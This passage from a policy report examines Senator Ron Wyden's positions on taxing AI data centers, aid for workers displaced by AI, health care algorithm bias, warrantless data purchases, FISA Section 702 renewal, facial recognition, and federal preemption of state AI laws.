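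A more basic criticism comes from Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, they argue that a special tax on AI cannot both slow its spread and raise a lot of money, because slower growth leaves less to tax. They would prefer to tax capital income more effectively, for example through higher corporate or capital gains rates, because investors are likely to receive much of the gain from AI. They cite projections that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056, and would still reach about 126% in the most favorable AI scenario.

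Gordon and Patel are probably right that a data center tax would do little about the national debt, but Wyden's stated aim is narrower. The staff expect construction to continue and want the money for affected workers and communities, so they have largely chosen to raise revenue rather than slow AI down. They also present the tax as an addition to measures such as a higher corporate rate. The argument for taxing capital income is more persuasive as a criticism of the tax's design, because a gross receipts tax ignores profit. An operator with a 10% margin would lose 30% of its profit to a 3% tax unless it could pass the cost on to customers, while a more profitable rival would lose a much smaller share.

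Congress has other ways to tax the industry. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists taxes on data, chips, AI companies' revenue and automation, as well as on data centers, but doesn't recommend any one of them.

On September 30, Wyden's office announced a separate bill to ban data centers on public land (*Wyden Introduces Bill to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*, 2026). In November, Wyden offered the ban as an amendment during debate on a bipartisan permitting bill, but Republicans blocked a vote (Common Dreams, *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers*, 2026).

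### Benefits for people who lose their jobs

Wyden released the draft Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on the same day as the draft data center tax, and wants the tax to help pay for aid to workers. Senators Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren are cosponsors. The draft was one of several recent proposals in Congress on AI and jobs, many of which focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

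Most of the draft would change unemployment insurance for everyone, regardless of why they lost their jobs. States run the system, and some pay benefits for no more than 12 weeks, while many others pay for up to 26. The draft would set federal minimum standards, cover more workers and extend benefits during downturns. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%.

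A jobseeker's allowance would cover gig workers and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance leaves out. The idea comes from an earlier bill by Wyden and Senator Bennet, which would have offered the allowance to self-employed people and first-time jobseekers, according to a summary from Bennet's office (2025). A large part of Wyden's response to AI is therefore an unemployment insurance plan that was not specifically about AI.

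That may be an advantage, because nobody has to prove why a job disappeared. But national unemployment has reached 8.5% only in severe recessions. If AI eliminated many translation or customer service jobs while the rest of the economy grew, the longest benefits might never start.

The new Transition Wages program would pay people displaced by AI while they studied or retrained. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of support, and also cites a Roll Call article that describes up to two years of income support and a pilot program for tuition assistance.

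It is less clear who would qualify. The Senate Finance Committee announced the program for workers "displaced by AI disruption" without defining the phrase, while Blake describes it as covering technological change in general. The difference could decide many claims. If a company buys a customer service chatbot, loses a major client and lays off 50 people in the same month, it may not know how many of them it would have kept without the chatbot. It may also have reasons to blame one cause or the other. Discussing the current bills in general, GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

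Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program with a similar test, gave income support and training to people who the Labor Department found had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Congress let the program's authorization lapse in 2022. A company's use of AI may leave no public record, unlike imports, which appear in customs data. A broad definition based on technological change would be easier to apply than one that required proof of AI's role, but it would also cost more.

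Blake notes that AI has not yet caused major job losses across the economy, and the cuts linked to it have been mostly in technology companies. This makes it hard to estimate what Transition Wages would cost or whether the data center tax would cover it. The tax could also raise too little in a recession, when unemployment spending rises sharply and data center receipts might well fall.

### Algorithms in health care

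Wyden's interest in health care algorithms is older. In October 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of a program that health systems widely used to help choose patients for extra care. The program used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how sick the patient was. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

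That December, Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to the FTC, the agency that runs Medicare and five large health insurers, asking what they were doing about bias in such systems. In February 2024, as chair, Wyden held a Finance Committee hearing on AI in health care at which Obermeyer testified. Wyden said AI was already making care more efficient but not enough was being done to protect patients from bias, and he promoted the Algorithmic Accountability Act as part of the solution.

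Obermeyer's study is good evidence for the Act's requirement to compare results between groups, but it also shows how a company could meet that requirement and miss the problem. The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a company that tested only those predictions would have found little wrong. The researchers found the bias when they compared the scores with measures of patients' health.

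Two days before the 2024 hearing, Medicare officials told the private insurers in Medicare Advantage that an algorithm could assist with coverage decisions, but that they had to consider each patient's circumstances. In January 2026, traditional Medicare, which had required advance approval for relatively few services, began a trial in six states that uses AI to help review requests for certain treatments. The private contractors that carry out the reviews earn a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to refuse care. Medicare requires a qualified clinician to make any decision to refuse payment.

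The Algorithmic Accountability Act would not apply to Medicare itself, which is a government program, but it might cover some of Medicare's contractors. The Finance Committee has more direct authority over Medicare because it can write the program's rules into law.

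## What limits does Wyden want on government surveillance and on federal override of state AI laws?

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would not apply to government agencies, so Wyden has tried to limit their use of personal data through separate surveillance bills. In particular, he has opposed agencies buying Americans' location and browsing data from brokers without a warrant, and the FBI searching for Americans' messages in communications that the government collected while spying on foreigners.

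### Buying data without a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of location records from someone's phone company. Some federal agencies have concluded that the ruling does not apply when they buy similar data. A weather app, for example, may record where a phone goes and pass the data to a broker, who sells it to an agency. The records usually carry an advertising number instead of a name, but the owner is easy to identify if the phone is at one address every night and another every workday.

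Wyden has gotten agencies to disclose much of what the public knows about these purchases. In January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told his office that it bought phone location data and had searched the U.S. portion without warrants five times in two and a half years. The National Security Agency (NSA) acknowledged three years later, after Wyden held up the nomination of its next director, that it bought records of Americans' internet connections. Such records can show which sites a person visits, but not what they write there. At an Intelligence Committee hearing in March 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed that the bureau buys commercial data and said the data had produced valuable intelligence.

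Wyden told Patel that AI made the practice especially dangerous, because agencies could use it to search huge amounts of private information. The labor required used to limit such searches in practice. An analyst who wanted to know which people at a protest had also visited a particular mosque or clinic had to match the records by hand or write software to do it. A language model can write and run that search from a one-sentence request, and an agency can repeat it for millions of people at little extra cost.

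Wyden's Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which he first introduced in 2021 with the Kentucky Republican Rand Paul, would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying such records. Agencies would need a court order to get the records from a broker, as they do from a phone company. The bill would also bar agencies from buying data that a seller obtained by deception or by breaking a website's terms of service. Wyden aimed that part at companies such as Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service from photographs it copied from social media.

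The House passed its version 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it and the bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. The Biden administration had opposed it, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could still buy data that American agencies could not. That is true, but private companies cannot arrest or deport anyone, and their access to the data is also a reason to restrict the brokers who sell it.

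### Searching for Americans under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the news site anoni.net.

Americans cannot be targets, but their messages to and from targets end up in the same databases. If an engineer in Portland emails a supplier in Istanbul whom the NSA is watching, the NSA gets the engineer's side of the exchange too. An FBI agent can later search for the engineer by name without going to a judge. Wyden wants to require a warrant for that search, but not for the original collection.

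The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Wyden introduced in 2023 with the Utah Republican Mike Lee, would have required such a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies and some other cases, and limited the buying of data from brokers. A 2026 version was one of three bipartisan bills that would have renewed Section 702 with new protections, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). EPIC blames the impasse on Republican leaders, who refused to allow floor votes on significant reforms. Neither chamber has passed Wyden's bill.

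The intelligence agencies value the program highly. The government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). But that figure covers the whole program, so it is little evidence of how much searches for Americans contribute.

In 2023 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told senators that a warrant requirement would in practice amount to a ban on these searches. The FBI argues that agents often search early in an investigation, before they have the evidence a judge would require, and may not have time to prepare an application. For example, they might be trying to find out whether foreign hackers have broken into an American company's network.

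An emergency exception addresses the concern about time fairly well. It does less to address the concern about evidence, because an agent who only suspects that a company is a victim may never have grounds for a warrant. The victim could consent to a search, but only after the FBI had worked out whom to ask. The number of searches is less of an obstacle than it used to be. FBI statistics reported by anoni.net show searches for Americans' data falling from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, or from about 327 a day to about 20.

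### The 2026 fight over renewal

Congress last renewed Section 702 in April 2024, for two years. A House amendment to require warrants failed in a 212-212 tie. Wyden voted against the final bill, which also widened the range of businesses the government could compel to help. He warned that the change could cover almost anyone with access to communications equipment, including people who install or repair it.

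When the law came up again in April 2026, the House voted against renewing it without changes. In *Wyden Speech After House Defeats Straight Reauthorization of FISA 702*, Wyden (2026) said on April 17 that he had "never seen such bipartisan, bicameral demand for real reform". According to The Washington Times (2026), Congress extended the law by 10 days and then by another 45, with the House passing the second extension by 261 votes to 111.

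The secret court that oversees Section 702 had issued a classified ruling on March 17, and Wyden wanted the public to see it before the Senate voted on a longer renewal. In return for the second extension, the Intelligence Committee's top Republican and Democrat, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, agreed to press the administration to finish its declassification review. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that Wyden read their letter aloud on the Senate floor. The government had still not published the ruling in early December.

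On June 5 the Senate voted 47 to 52 against advancing a renewal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Fails to Advance Spy Powers Tool Before Leaving DC* (2026). Seven Republicans joined every Democrat except John Fetterman in opposing it, Common Dreams (2026) reported. Five days later Wyden proposed a five-week extension with new transparency requirements, but Senate Republicans blocked it, according to his office's *Republicans Block Wyden Bill to Extend FISA for Five Weeks* (2026). The law expired on June 12.

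This does not show that a majority supported warrants, because Democrats were also demanding that President Trump drop his choice for acting director of national intelligence, Bill Pulte, a mortgage official. Democratic support for renewal collapsed over that choice, but only temporarily, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Warner and Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, were again pushing for renewal by November.

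The lapse has not stopped the surveillance either. The law's transition rules keep existing court orders in effect until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The court had approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027.

Supporters of renewal want to act before the new Congress arrives. In November three senior officials, including the director of national intelligence, warned Congress that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Demand Progress, a civil liberties group, and 26 other organizations wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the plan (Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026)).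 The matter was still undecided on November 18.

The best evidence that waiting helps Wyden comes from Himes, who argued for acting quickly because "it's going to be a very different 702" if Congress renews it early next year (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

### What Wyden can say about secret programs

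Wyden receives classified briefings as a member of the Intelligence Committee, and Senate rules forbid him to reveal what he learns in them. The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say on the Senate floor, but the Senate could still punish a member who disclosed secrets there, for instance by removing them from the committee or expelling them. The committee can vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide.

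Wyden can ask questions in open hearings, press for declassification, and warn that something is wrong without describing it. In 2011 he said Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, the main surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks. Two years later Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency had used the law to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In February 2026 Wyden published a letter to the director of the CIA saying only that he had sent a classified letter that day expressing deep concerns about CIA activities.

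Wyden's record is a reason to take such warnings seriously, but the public cannot judge them when he makes them, nor can it judge the dispute over the March 17 ruling. One Senate speech in the Congressional Record alleged "serious abuses of section 702" and violations of constitutional rights, but an outsider cannot tell how many people the abuses affected or whether a warrant rule would have prevented them.

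### Facial recognition and commercial AI

Immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a photograph of someone's face with government databases. In September 2025 Wyden joined Ed Markey and other senators in urging Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to stop using it. In February 2026 he, Markey and fellow Oregon senator Jeff Merkley backed a bill to bar ICE and Customs and Border Protection from using facial recognition at all, but Congress has not passed it.

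Agents say the app helps them quickly identify people, including those who carry no documents or give a false name. But a false match on the street can lead to detention, with little chance to challenge it first. A ban would remove both the risk and the benefit. Wyden's usual remedy, a warrant, would not fit well here because agents would struggle to name a person they haven't identified in a warrant application.

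Wyden has also criticized private surveillance networks that federal agents can access through local police. Flock Safety sells cameras that read license plates and use AI to recognize vehicles. In 2025 the company agreed with Wyden to limit some out-of-state searches of Oregon data. But that October he wrote to Flock that abuse was inevitable and advised communities to reconsider having the cameras.

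The military's use of commercial AI raises the data broker problem again. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused a Pentagon demand to allow all lawful uses of its technology, because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in effect that requiring uses to be lawful would do little to limit surveillance, because agencies may legally buy records of Americans' movements and browsing, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Wyden's bills would restrict the purchase of this data whichever model an agency used, while a company's contract terms apply only to its own models.

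### Attempts to override state AI laws

Wyden wants federal law to limit what agencies do with data, but he has not tried to make it the only law on AI. Section 11 of the 2025 Algorithmic Accountability Act preserves state, tribal, city and local laws, so the Act would set a minimum. New York City could keep its hiring audits, and a state could require more than the FTC does. Section 10 would have the FTC work with state regulators toward consistent treatment of automated decision systems, though the FTC could not force them to agree.

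Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have repeatedly sought preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for 10 years. The ban also covered automated decision systems, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, so it would have blocked enforcement of the kind of state law most similar to Wyden's own bill.

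The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban. Wyden voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, attributes the defeat largely to how the sponsors drafted the measure to fit the special rules for budget bills. An effort to put preemption in that year's defense bill also failed.

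President Trump then turned to an executive order, signed on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, but the administration can sue states and use federal money to pressure them. The order threatened some states' broadband funding and told agencies to consider attaching conditions to other grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

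Six days later Markey introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, with Wyden as a cosponsor, according to Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025). The bill would bar federal spending to carry out the order. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *States’ Right to Regulate AI Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action on the bill after its introduction.

Two later proposals offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged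 unsafe. The bill would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear which state laws the bill would override.

Wyden does not appear to have commented publicly on the September draft or explained his views on preemption at length. His vote, his support for Markey's bill and Section 11 all suggest that he opposes overriding state AI laws, but they do not prove that he would reject every compromise. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, for example, cosponsored Markey's bill and was also the leading Democrat in the September talks.

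### What Colorado could lose

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. The law closely resembled Wyden's bill. It would have required annual impact assessments and made companies take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. After two years of pressure from business groups and a lawsuit by xAI, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops both of those requirements but retains duties to disclose the use of AI and keep records. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected it to start on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's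 lawsuit delayed it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

When a software ranking materially influences a Colorado employer's decision to reject a job applicant, the state's new law requires the employer to describe the software's role to the applicant within 30 days, according to CFO Dive. A broad federal override could take away that right, and Wyden's Act would not replace it because the Act would not require companies to tell people about automated decisions.

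Supporters of a single national rule cite cost and competition with China. In the December order, Trump argued that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win, and he said a patchwork of state rules would be hard on startups (SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order* (2025)). Differing rules do add costs. An employer hiring in both Denver and New York may need an independent audit for one city and a system for giving individual explanations for the other, and a small company has fewer sales to spread the expense over. The argument about China seems weaker for laws like Colorado's, which govern how employers and landlords use software, than for laws on developing the most advanced models.

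Opponents reply that Congress has offered little to replace the state laws. Markey and Warren cited Congress's "repeated failure" to pass technology regulations when they urged Democrats to keep preemption out of the defense bill. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the 10-year ban. One of them, Nick Brown of Washington, said that if the federal government was "taking a back seat on AI", it should not stop states from protecting people (Washington State Attorney General's Office).

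The September draft would partly answer this objection for catastrophic risks, because it would create federal duties for the companies that build the most advanced models. It would not obviously help the rejected applicant in Colorado. If its final text also overrode state laws on hiring, housing and credit, Congress would remove those protections and regulate a different problem instead.
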